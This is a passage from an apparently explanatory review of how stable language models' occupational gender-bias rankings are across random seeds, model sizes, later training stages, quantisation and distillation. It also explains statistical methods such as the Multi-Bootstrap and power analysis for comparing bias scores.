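The last quantity, ρ, accounts for shifts that affect both occupations together. Thurstone gives the example of a judge in a generous mood, who rates both handwriting samples higher than usual. Similarly, a run that leans towards "he" overall raises both occupations' ratios without changing their order. When ρ is close to 1, most of the variation is shared and reversals are rare.

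The table uses σ = 0.3. Two occupations swap places between two separate runs when exactly one run has the reversed order, so the probability of a swap is 2P(1 − P).

| Gap d | Ratio of the two pronoun ratios | Reversed in one run, ρ = 0 | Swapped between two runs, ρ = 0 | Reversed in one run, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 32% | 43% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 12% | 21% | 0.4% |
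| 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.9% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.02% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |

When the gap between two occupations is 0.2, one's pronoun ratio is 22% higher than the other's on average, but their order still reverses in about one run in three. With a gap of 1.5, the order almost never reverses.

The right value of σ for BERT is unknown, and a larger one would make swaps more frequent. A log-scale standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 0.3, which is in the lower part of RoBERTa's range. The top of that range, 0.95, corresponds to a σ of about 0.8. At that σ, even two occupations separated by a gap of 1.5 would swap places in about 9% of runs if their deviations were unrelated. But RoBERTa's fluctuations occurred within one run and were probably partly shared between occupations, so they are not a direct estimate of σ between seeds.

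Some occupations also vary much more than others. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives a version of Thurstone's formula for unrelated deviations with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, which divides the gap by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). At a gap of 0.5, two steady occupations with σ = 0.2 swap places in about 4% of runs. If one of them has σ = 0.8 instead, the chance rises to 27%, so a single unstable occupation can move past many steady ones.

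### Which parts of a ranking are fragile

The next table combines the two formulas to show which pairs of occupations account for the swaps. It assumes that scores in two runs correlate at 0.60, that the occupations' averages are normally distributed, and that each occupation's scores vary independently and by the same amount around its average. It sorts the pairs by the gap between their averages and divides them into four equal groups. Gaps are in standard deviations of the occupations' averages, so the result does not depend on a guess about σ.

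| Pairs, by gap | Gap in standard deviations | Share that swaps between two runs | Share of all swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter | under 0.45 | 48% | 41% |
| Next quarter | 0.45 to 0.95 | 40% | 34% |
| Next quarter | 0.95 to 1.63 | 24% | 20% |
| Farthest quarter | over 1.63 | 6% | 5% |

Three quarters of the swaps occur in the half of pairs that are closest together. For the closest quarter of pairs, the order in one run predicts the order in another hardly better than chance. The order is especially likely to change in the middle of a long ranking, because most occupations are close together there.

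Claims about occupations at the extremes are safer, but only if they are broad. Under the same assumptions, an occupation among the ten most male-coded of 923 in one run has about a 3% chance of being in the more female-coded half in another. Its chance of making the top ten again is only about 19%, so two runs would typically share about two of their ten most male-coded occupations. At a correlation of 0.95, they would share about seven. An occupation that drops out of the top ten in another run may well still be strongly male-coded there.

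Some extreme associations recur in different models. *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (2020) tested several question-answering models and found that they consistently linked "nurse", "model" and "dancer" with female names. One model, based on DistilBERT, favoured men so strongly that even its highest female score was negative, but the occupations it linked most with women were consistent with those of the other models. Because these models differ in more than their seeds, the result suggests that some of the strongest associations can persist through larger changes than a new seed.

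*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies a language model trained over several rounds on synthetic text. It scores each profession by how much less probable biographies of women are than biographies of men, so a positive score leans male. In the first round, "composer" scored 0.0195 and "architect" 0.0184. They swapped places in the second round and swapped back in the third. The other 35 pairs among nine of the professions, from "accountant" to "DJ", kept their order in every round. The score for "architect" fell just below zero in the last round, but this did not change its rank.

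The step from the starting model to the first round reversed more pairs, seven of the 36. "Dentist" fell from 0.085 to −0.038 and dropped below four other professions, including "attorney", which had scored 0.11 lower. That gap was more than a third of the range across all nine professions. "Chiropractor" had the highest score throughout. A change in the training data can therefore reverse pairs whose scores are too far apart for small random variation to explain the reversal.

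The gaps between scores are more informative than the ranks when a ranking comes from one checkpoint. If "librarian" is 40 places above "tailor" but their log ratios differ by only 0.05, another run could easily reverse their order. Broad groups, such as strongly male, strongly female and unclear, would suit scores from a single checkpoint better than a numbered list. With several runs, researchers could report a confidence set for each occupation, which is the range of ranks it might plausibly hold.

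## Whether size and later training settle the ranking

If the training text determines the ranking, larger models and longer training should make it more stable. A model that is larger or trained for longer can match the proportions of "he" and "she" in the text more closely, so scores from different runs should become more alike. But if the training objective doesn't fully determine the ranking, greater size and longer training may not make it more stable, because two models with different rankings can have the same low error.

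Most studies of size and training stage report only one bias score per model, which does not show whether occupations swap places.

### Level, spread and order

A model's scores can change in level (all occupations move towards men or women together), in spread (the scores move further apart or closer together) or in order. The table gives invented log pronoun ratios for a model and three variants, each changed in only one of these ways. Positive scores lean male. The table also gives the average bias score and agreement, which is the share of occupations that lean towards their majority gender. As before, most carpenters and doctors are men, and most librarians and nurses are women.

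| Invented figures | Original | Level lowered | Spread doubled | Order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Doctor | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Librarian | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Nurse | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Agreement | 100% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Average bias score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

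Only the last variant reverses the order of two occupations, "doctor" and "librarian". Lowering the level flips the sign for "doctor" and reduces agreement, and doubling the spread doubles the average bias score, but neither changes the ranking.

We can write the score of occupation o in model variant v as

score(o, v) = L(v) + S(v) × z(o) + d(o, v)

Here L is the level, S is the spread (always positive), z is the occupation's position on a scale that all variants share, and d is the variant's own deviation for that occupation. The difference between two occupations, o and p, is

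S(v) × [z(o) − z(p)] + d(o, v) − d(p, v)

The level cancels out of the difference between two occupations. If there are no deviations, the sign of that difference depends only on z, so the occupations are in the same order in every variant.

Spread does matter once there are deviations, because a wider gap is harder to reverse. In the earlier example, widening the gap between two occupations from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the chance of a reversal from 12% to 0.9%. A larger model with stronger stereotypes could therefore have a steadier ranking, but only if its deviations do not grow in proportion.

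### Fewer errors, more of them stereotyped

Tal and colleagues published the main study of size and occupational bias in encoders in 2022. They compared two sizes of RoBERTa, three of DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) and three of T5, a Google model that also learns by filling gaps in text. The largest T5 they tested had 3 billion weights. They used the sentence "[blank] worked as a [occupation]" to calculate the prior-corrected log score for each occupation. A software problem kept DeBERTa out of this test.

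The average bias score rose with size in both RoBERTa and T5. Agreement also rose with size in T5 but was the same for the two RoBERTa models. Two other wordings gave similar results, except that agreement did not keep rising for the largest T5 when the verb was "is". In the terms of the table above, the larger models probably had a wider spread. Tal and colleagues did not compare the order of the occupations between model sizes.

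Their Winogender results seem to show the opposite, since larger models were more accurate and made fewer gender errors. They fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used this task to test whether the models could tell which person a pronoun refers to. They counted a gender error whenever changing the pronoun's gender changed the model's answer.

However, a larger share of the remaining errors were stereotypical. Tal and colleagues called a gender error stereotypical if the model failed on the sentence where the stereotype points to the wrong person, for example where "she" is the engineer. If the model failed only on the other version, they called the error anti-stereotypical. The table shows each type as a percentage of all the model's errors.

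| Model | Gender errors | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa large | 32% | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa base | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa large | 22% | 21% | 1% |
| T5 base | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| T5 large | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| T5 3B | 17% | 16% | 1% |

The stereotypical share rose at every step in all three families, but the share of all gender errors fell from 20% to 17% between the two larger T5 models.

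Suppose the smallest DeBERTa makes 100 errors and the largest makes 40. By the percentages in the table, the smallest makes 17 stereotypical errors and the largest about 16. The number barely changes, but the share more than doubles because the other errors fall from 83 to 24. A larger model may be better at the grammar and still make mistakes where a stereotype points to the wrong answer. Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, which fits the pronoun test, but a higher share of stereotypical errors doesn't mean users would see more of them.

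### One checkpoint per size

Tal and colleagues tested one pretrained checkpoint of each size, so any difference between two sizes also includes the difference between two pretraining seeds, which can be large. Sellam and colleagues found that the bias correlation had a standard deviation of 0.11 across BERT Base seeds. The difference between two seeds would then have a standard deviation of 0.11 × √2, or about 0.16, and about one pair of seeds in six would differ by at least 0.22, the gap Webster and colleagues found between two sizes of ALBERT.

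A trend that recurs in several families is harder to attribute to chance. If size had no effect, every order of the checkpoints within a family would be equally likely. RoBERTa has two possible orders, and DeBERTa and T5 have six each, so the probability that the stereotypical share rises with each increase in size in all three families would be 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 72. For the average bias score, which covers only RoBERTa and T5, the probability would be 1 in 12. Results from the alternative wordings don't strengthen this evidence much, because they come from the same checkpoints.

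The 1 in 72 figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a trend, since Tal and colleagues looked at several measures and a clear trend in any of them would have been notable. But Aribandi and colleagues, who had five seeds per size, also found that BERT Large preferred stereotyped sentences slightly more often on average than BERT Base. Larger size probably strengthens stereotypes in these encoders, though we can't tell by how much from one checkpoint per size.

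Fine-tuning also adds random variation to the Winogender results. Tal and colleagues trained five versions and kept the one that performed best on validation data. Because accuracy poorly predicts gender scores, this is close to choosing one of the five at random. They did not report how much the five differed in gender errors.

A direct test of convergence would need models trained from several random seeds at each size. Researchers would score the same occupations in every model and correlate the scores between models of the same size. If rankings converge as models get larger, this correlation should rise with size. The *PolyPythias* checkpoints would allow this test for small generative models.

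### Size in generative models

In generative models, the overall share of male characters can change with model size while the ranking of occupations stays broadly similar. Chen and colleagues included three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 in their story-writing test. The table compares each model's share of male characters with human ratings of the same occupations.

| Gemma 2 size | Average male share, relative to human ratings | Kendall's tau with human ratings | Pairs in the opposite order to the ratings |
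|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 19 points lower | 0.74 | 13% |
| 9 billion | 34 points lower | 0.69 | 15% |
| 27 billion | 23 points lower | 0.72 | 14% |

The last column is again calculated from tau. The level rose in some cases and fell in others, by up to 14 points, while agreement with the human ranking hardly changed.

The three models agree with the human ratings to a similar degree, but they may still rank the occupations differently. Two models order a pair of occupations differently when exactly one of them departs from the human order. The 2-billion and 9-billion models could therefore disagree on as few as 2% or 3% of pairs, if they mostly depart from the human order on the same pairs, or on as many as 28%, if they never do. The upper limit is close to the 30% estimated for two BERT seeds whose scores correlate at 0.60. Comparing the models' rankings with each other would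 show how often they disagree.

The commercial models in the study show no sign of converging on the human ranking either. Tau was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. It was 0.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.64 for the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models may differ in more than size, since their developers don't publish full training details.

Studies of other gender stereotypes also find effects of size. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested 24 models in several languages and found that the gap between their treatment of masculine and feminine stereotypes grew with model size. This is a change in spread rather than order, and the stereotypes are not about occupations. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) reports that a smaller and a larger Qwen2.5 model linked gender differently to social details such as a person's type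 of work. It attributes the difference to the number of weights because the models share their architecture and training data. But their random seeds could also differ, and the comparison can't separate the effect of seed from that of size.

### When gender appears during pretraining

Longer training could settle the ranking even if greater size doesn't. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tracked gender scores through the training of an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. They trained it on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, using three random seeds. Each run made 40 passes (epochs) through the text, and they saved checkpoints during training.

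Each of 54 occupations received two scores. The first measured how far the occupation's vector lay towards the male or female side of a line that separates words such as "father" and "mother". The second was a version of the similarity difference, based on the model's internal vectors for 276 template sentences.

The model's representation of gender developed in three phases. During roughly the first 30% of epoch 1, it shifted between different forms. The word vectors then reorganised around one of these forms until about epoch 3, and the resulting gender distinction grew stronger for the rest of training. The occupations' average distance from neutral grew fastest in the first half of epoch 1 and levelled off in the last 20 epochs.

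This levelling off is weak evidence that the model had reached a final ranking, since the average can stay stable while the order changes. Van der Wal and colleagues also lowered the learning rate at epoch 20, which reduced how much each training step changed the weights. The scores may have settled partly because the model could no longer change much.

Occupations acquired their gender associations at different points in training. "Nurse" leaned female earlier than "receptionist", though both ended up strongly female. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training text, in which "nurse" appeared 783 times and "receptionist" 66 times, and "nurse" was also more closely associated with female words. An early checkpoint can therefore rank two occupations far apart only because the model learned about one of them sooner, and longer training would correct this.

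The correlation between the vector scores and the workforce figures rose to about 0.4 by epoch 3 and then stayed there. The ranking could still have changed a good deal after that, because two sets of scores that each correlate at 0.4 with the same figures can correlate with each other at anything from −0.68 to 1. Reordering as extreme as the bottom of that range is unlikely within one run.

Even at epoch 40, the two ways of scoring occupations correlated at only about 0.6 in the same models, which is about as low as the correlation between different BERT seeds on a single test. Van der Wal and colleagues mostly averaged their results over the three seeds, and they say others should check whether the findings hold for different starting weights.

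Klein and colleagues applied a similar method to a Dutch BERT, which they trained for 100 epochs on 508 books. At each checkpoint they trained a new classifier to separate male from female words using the model's vectors. Accuracy was about 50% at the start, no better than chance, and passed 68% by the end of epoch 2. After epoch 20 it levelled off just above 92%. The model's general prediction error also dropped suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, so gender became easy to classify at about the time the model improved at Dutch overall.

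The classifier learned from explicitly gendered words, such as those for "father" and "mother". Its steady accuracy means that the model kept masculine and feminine words apart, but the occupations could still have moved between the two groups. Each checkpoint had its own classifier, so the direction that separates the groups could also have changed.

Klein and colleagues then tested occupations in 5,148 short sentences that stated the person's gender, such as "the woman is a plumber", and checked whether the occupation's vector fell on the correct side. It did in 82.5% of the sentences where the stated gender matched the job's majority gender and in 43.7% of those where it did not. Dutch has specifically female forms of many job titles. In sentences about a woman in a male-dominated job, accuracy was 83% with the female form but only 9% with the general form.

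The study therefore shows a persistent male default for general job titles, but it covers only one training run and did not track the ranking of occupations across checkpoints. For English encoders, the best evidence on whether the ranking settles is still the fluctuations that Tang and Jiang found late in training, which suggest that it settles only partly.

### After pretraining

Chatbots go through several stages of training after pretraining. In OLMo 3, the base model first learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gadhia and colleagues studied the version with 7 billion weights after pretraining and after each later stage.

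| Checkpoint | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

All three checkpoints clearly wrote about women more often than the base model did. The rise from 2.31 to 3.14 is less certain, because the intervals overlap and each compares a checkpoint only with the base model. The base model was also prompted to continue a first-person description, while the three checkpoints followed an instruction, so the change in prompt could account for part of the first increase.

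The share of female characters can shift without any change to the model's weights. Giving the worker a university education doubled the odds of a female character, and raising the temperature by one standard deviation lowered them by 29%.

These shifts are small compared with the differences between occupations. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The odds for a secretary were therefore more than 1,000 times those for a carpenter. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted through later training.

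The form of their regression shows why it cannot detect reordering. Leaving out education and temperature, it is

log odds(o, m) = c + a(m) + b(o)

where a(m) is the effect of checkpoint m and b(o) is the effect of occupation o. The difference between two occupations is b(o) − b(p) at every checkpoint. Detecting reordering would require an interaction, a further term g(o, m) that lets each occupation respond differently to each stage.

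In the plotted rates, the male-dominated jobs stay at the bottom. The rates are good evidence for the extremes of the ranking but weaker evidence for the middle. The odds for doctors, gardeners and scientists, which fall in the middle, did not differ significantly from those for artists even with all four checkpoints combined. Each checkpoint has only 160 stories per occupation, so the standard error of an occupation's share of women is up to 4 percentage points.

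The choice of occupations also makes the ranking look steadier than a longer one would. Gadhia and colleagues picked the 15 jobs from across a list of 84 they had sorted by the share of women in the workforce. Jobs far apart on such a list rarely swap places, and a ranking of all 84 would contain many closer pairs.

An older model from the same developers appears to have changed more. Thaler and colleagues report how far OLMo 7B's texts were from an even gender split in each sector, before and after fine-tuning. In the base model, life and social science was 28 percentage points from an even split, or about 22% women, while personal care was 2 points away. In the most heavily tuned version, the gaps were 31 and 27 points. These figures don't show which gender was in the majority, but science was among the sectors where women's share had risen most relative to the training text, so it was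 probably about 80% female. If so, science now had a similar share of women to personal care, and perhaps a higher one. These estimates assume that the occupations within each sector lean toward the same gender.

Construction remained strongly male, though women's share rose from about 7% to 27%. The two OLMo studies are therefore consistent on the most male-dominated jobs, but results from the older model suggest that fine-tuning can reorder other occupations. Different prompts may explain some of the change here too.

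### Compressed and distilled models

Developers often shrink a finished model to run on cheaper hardware. The most common method is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16. The compressed copy comes from the same training run as the original, so comparing the two models' scores shows how sensitive the scores are to small changes in the weights.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised copies on 13 bias tests. On two multiple-choice tests, 13% to 14% of answers changed even when the overall bias score did not change significantly. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Answers the model had been very uncertain about changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. One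 would expect this pattern if near ties cause much of the instability.

Among five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, the effect of quantisation on bias scores did not consistently rise or fall with size. Precision mattered more, since 4-bit copies changed four to six times as much as 8-bit copies. Quantisation also changed the ranking of models. On one test of conversations, the 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model moved from fifth least biased to first after 4-bit quantisation, while a small Llama model dropped from second to fourth.

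Quantisation can appear to strengthen or weaken stereotypes depending on the test. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) applied seven forms of quantisation to four models in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. On WinoBias, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences tended to grow. On another test, which uses paired sentences, strong quantisation moved the models' scores closer to the neutral score of 50%. Cutting one Llama model's weights to 3 bits lowered its score from 73.4% to 66.7%.

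That doesn't necessarily mean weaker stereotypes, because a model that chose at random would also score 50%. The same Llama model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.1% to 42.6%, so it had lost much of its ability. The growing gap on WinoBias also fits this explanation, if a weaker model relies more on stereotypes when it fails to follow the grammar.

Both studies report scores for whole tests or social groups, so they don't show whether quantisation makes occupations swap places in the ranking. Researchers could check this with little compute by scoring a long list of occupations in a model and its quantised copies. Any swaps would come from rounding the weights and not from a different training run, so they would provide a minimum to compare with the differences between seeds.

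Distillation changes a model more, because it trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) examines cases where a student gave a stereotyped answer that it had not given before this training. In one pairing, the teacher had given the same stereotyped answer in only 4.9% of these cases and refused to answer in 94.6%. Refusal was the teacher's most common response in every pairing. The study does not break down its results by occupation, but it suggests that a student's stereotypes can differ considerably from its teacher's. A bias score for the teacher is therefore a poor substitute for testing the student.

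## How to test whether a difference is real

A difference between two bias scores can strongly support one claim while giving almost no support to another. Sellam and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical experiment. A researcher measures a bias correlation of 0.35 on one BERT checkpoint, applies a treatment meant to reduce bias, and gets 0.25. The researcher then trains a new checkpoint from scratch with the same treatment and gets 0.30.

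A claim about only these three files and the occupations in the test needs no further testing, because anyone who repeats the measurement will get the same numbers. The results are weak evidence that the treatment works on BERT in general. The drop from 0.35 to 0.25 happened in one checkpoint and may not happen in others. The gap of 0.05 between the original and the new checkpoint is even weaker evidence. With the standard deviation of 0.11 found across BERT seeds, two untreated seeds would differ by more than 0.05 about three quarters of the time.

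A claim can also be about just the tested occupations or about occupations in general. The table lists the sources of random variation that matter for each kind of claim.

| Claim about | The occupations in the test | Occupations in general |
|---|---|---|
| One released model | None, apart from sampling noise in generated text | Choice of occupations |
| The recipe that made it | Training seeds | Training seeds and choice of occupations |

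Test sentences raise the same issue as occupations, since a researcher may want to generalise beyond the particular templates.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for test questions. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the test questions are only a sample of that set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out.

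Generalising in this way assumes that the occupations in the test resemble a random sample. Researchers usually pick them by hand, and no statistical method can make up for a list that leaves out whole sectors.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data in hand, as if those data were the whole population. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for claims about a recipe, where both the training runs and the test items are samples. For the bias correlation of 25 runs on 60 occupations, it works like this:

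1. Draw 25 runs at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way.
3. Calculate the bias correlation of each drawn run on the drawn occupations. If several fine-tuned models share a pretraining seed, average their results.
4. Average over the drawn runs and store the result.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times, for instance 1,000.

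The middle 95% of the stored averages gives a confidence interval. All the drawn runs use the same drawn occupations because an unusual occupation can affect every run at once.

With nₛ runs and nₒ occupations, the variance of the average is roughly

variance = Vₛ / nₛ + Vₒ / nₒ

where Vₛ reflects how much the results differ between runs and Vₒ how much they depend on individual occupations. Training more runs shrinks only the first term, so a short list of occupations limits the precision however many runs there are.

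Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for averages over items, such as accuracy, when there are many runs and many items. A correlation is not an average over items, but they conjecture that the method extends to measures that behave like averages in large samples, as correlations normally do.

The procedure changes slightly with the design of the comparison:

- In a paired design, each treated model comes from the same pretrained checkpoint as an untreated one. The bootstrap draws the pairs together, so anything peculiar to a checkpoint largely cancels out.
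- In an unpaired design, the two recipes have separate runs. The bootstrap draws runs independently for each recipe but uses the same occupations for both.
- In a fixed-baseline design, the researcher compares many runs with a single number, such as a human score or one published model. Only the runs and the test items vary, and the baseline counts as exact.

To test whether a treatment lowers the bias correlation, the researcher calculates the share of resamples in which the correlation is higher with the treatment than without it. This share is a one-sided p-value, so a researcher who would have reported a change in either direction should double it.

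### Testing counterfactual data augmentation

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which means training on text in which gendered pronouns have been swapped at random to weaken the link between pronouns and words such as "nurse". They trained each of their 25 BERT checkpoints on such text for another 50,000 steps. They also trained 25 new models on it from scratch, for two million steps each. As before, they built five pronoun-resolving models on each checkpoint and measured the bias correlation on Winogender.

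| Comparison | What the bootstrap resampled | Bias correlation | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT and extra CDA training (paired) | Seeds and occupations | 0.423 and 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Extra CDA training and CDA from the start (unpaired) | Seeds and occupations | 0.256 and 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| The same | Seeds only | 0.264 and 0.194 | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| The same | Occupations only | 0.259 and 0.193 | −0.067 | 0.053 |

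The first result is strong. Extra CDA training lowered the bias correlation for most seeds, while average accuracy hardly changed (0.626 and 0.623). A correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so CDA must have changed their pattern. The comparison has no control checkpoints with 50,000 extra steps on ordinary text, but 2.5% more training is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

The other three rows compare the same models, but the p-value ranges from 0.005 to 0.132 because each row tests a different claim. When the bootstrap resamples only seeds, the claim is that training with CDA from the start lowers the correlation on these 60 occupations, and the evidence for it is good. When it resamples only occupations, the claim is about these particular checkpoints and occupations in general. The claim covers the two recipes and occupations in general only when the bootstrap resamples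 both, and the evidence for that claim is weak. Sellam and colleagues warn that leaving out either source can lead to overconfident conclusions.

The p-values also show that the choice of occupations adds more uncertainty than the choice of seeds. If the resampled differences follow a normal curve, dividing each difference by the z-value for its p-value gives a standard error of about 0.027 from seeds, 0.041 from occupations and 0.057 from both. Even unlimited training runs would leave a standard error of about 0.041, so a longer list of occupations would help more than additional runs.

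The 95% interval for the difference between the two forms of CDA runs from about −0.18 to 0.05 (standard error 0.057), so CDA from the start could be much better than extra CDA training or slightly worse. The p-value of 0.132 therefore does not show that they are equally effective. Sellam and colleagues also hid 20 words per passage when they trained the CDA models from scratch, compared with up to 80 for the original BERT runs, so the swapped pronouns may not be the only cause of any difference.

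### How many seeds a comparison needs

A standard deviation of 0.11 between seeds makes comparisons of single runs nearly useless. If the runs vary normally, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 0.16 about 30% of the time, and 0.16 is the whole effect of extra CDA training. (Each run's figure here is already an average over five pronoun models. Single pronoun models would vary more.)

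Averaging over seeds reduces this noise. For two unpaired groups with the same standard deviation σ between seeds, the number of seeds needed in each group is

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference. The value 1.96 sets the usual two-sided 5% threshold, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ = 0.11, detecting a difference of 0.162 takes about 8 seeds per group, and detecting 0.064 takes roughly 46. These figures ignore variation from the choice of occupations. Very small groups need about one more seed because the researcher must also estimate σ.

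| Seeds per group | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

With 25 seeds per group, Sellam and colleagues had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.064, even if occupations had added no uncertainty.

Pairing treated and untreated models from the same checkpoint can substantially reduce the number of models needed. If the paired scores correlate at ρ, the required number of pairs is (1 − ρ) times the number of models each group would need without pairing. At ρ = 0.5, for example, 23 pairs would be enough instead of two groups of 46.

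The calculation needs a value for σ, or for the standard deviation of the paired differences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds and deciding on the smallest difference worth detecting. With ten seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the pilot's estimate, and the required number of seeds depends on its square. Even with the 25 BERT runs, the estimate of 0.11 has a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.15, so detecting a difference of 0.064 could take about 28 to 90 seeds per group.

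### Why five seeds are too few for a bootstrap

Many studies of seed effects use five runs, from which a bootstrap can draw only 126 different sets of five. The resulting intervals are also too narrow, because the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by about 11% at this size and puts its limits about 1.96 standard errors from the average, instead of the 2.78 given by a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the runs vary normally, a nominal 95% interval will contain the recipe's true average only about 85% of the time with five runs, and about 93% with 25.

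A similar problem arises whenever test results come from a few separate sources, as they do with a few training runs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems that a program had generated from templates. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates gave intervals with 93% coverage for 20 templates and 85% for 10. On programming tasks from two software projects, coverage was 53%. With one project it was zero, since there was nothing to resample.

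Small p-values from five pairs can be misleading. If a treatment helps with all five seeds, every resampled average is also positive, so resampling the seeds gives a p-value of zero however small the gains are. But a treatment with no effect would appear to help with all five seeds by chance once in 32 tries, so an exact test based only on the direction of the five differences cannot give a p-value below 0.031.

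Sellam and colleagues compared BERT after one million and two million training steps, using five pairs of models, one pair per seed. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, and they report a p-value below 0.001. The improvement may well be real, but five pairs can give such a small p-value only if the test assumes something about how the differences vary, such as that they follow a normal distribution.

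In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) advise against using a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 samples and prefer Welch's t-test for comparing two groups. Welch's test divides the difference between the averages by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. It compares the result with a t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviations. With five BERT seeds per group and a standard deviation of 0.11 in each, the average bias correlations would have to differ by about 0.16 to be significantly different.

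Even the right test can indicate a difference where none exists. Colas and colleagues compared five runs each of two algorithms on a simulated running task. Welch's test gave p = 0.031 and the bootstrap interval excluded zero. Both results indicated a difference, but the algorithms performed equally well. With fewer runs, the wrong method can even appear better. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compares two ways of resampling data in a different kind of machine learning. In one case, the new method did slightly better on the first seed, but the old one did significantly better across 100 seeds.

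### Too few test sentences

Having many seeds doesn't help if the test has too few independent items. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculates how many sentences a test needs to establish that a model is more accurate on stereotyped sentences than on others. The method uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value at any sample size. For a test with equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, a gap of δ and 95% confidence, the requirement is

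n > (2σ² + 4δ/3) × ln 40 / δ²

where σ² is the variance of a single sentence's contribution to the estimate. Ethayarajh sets σ² to 4, its highest possible value. A gap of 5 percentage points then requires 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as the 3,160 in WinoBias. By the same formula, WinoBias can establish only gaps of 9.75 points or more.

These numbers are very conservative. The variance reaches 4 only for a model that gets almost every sentence wrong. For a model with a 30% error rate, the variance is about 1.2 and the formula requires about 3,600 sentences. An ordinary normal approximation would require only about 1,300, and by that standard WinoBias is easily large enough to establish a gap of 5 points.

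Both calculations assume that the sentences are independent, and this may be the more serious problem. WinoBias has 40 occupations, or 79 sentences per occupation. Several sentences about nurses tell a researcher less than the same number about different jobs, because a model may treat them all alike. The design effect measures how much this similarity inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

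Here m is the number of sentences per occupation and ρ is the correlation between the results of two sentences about the same occupation. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 4.9, and the 3,160 sentences would be equivalent to about 645 independent ones. Ethayarajh's conclusion that WinoBias is too small could then be right, but for a different reason.

The effect can be large. In Qiu's experiment, the standard deviation of a score on 100 maths problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, but 9.2 points when all came from ten templates. The formula underestimated this increase, mainly because the pool of templates was so small that drawing 100 used up much of it.

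Resampling whole occupations accounts for the similarity between sentences about the same occupation. Sellam and colleagues did this for the bias correlation, but for accuracy they resampled the 720 Winogender sentences one by one, which probably understates the uncertainty. The differences in accuracy were still not significant, so this did not affect the conclusion.

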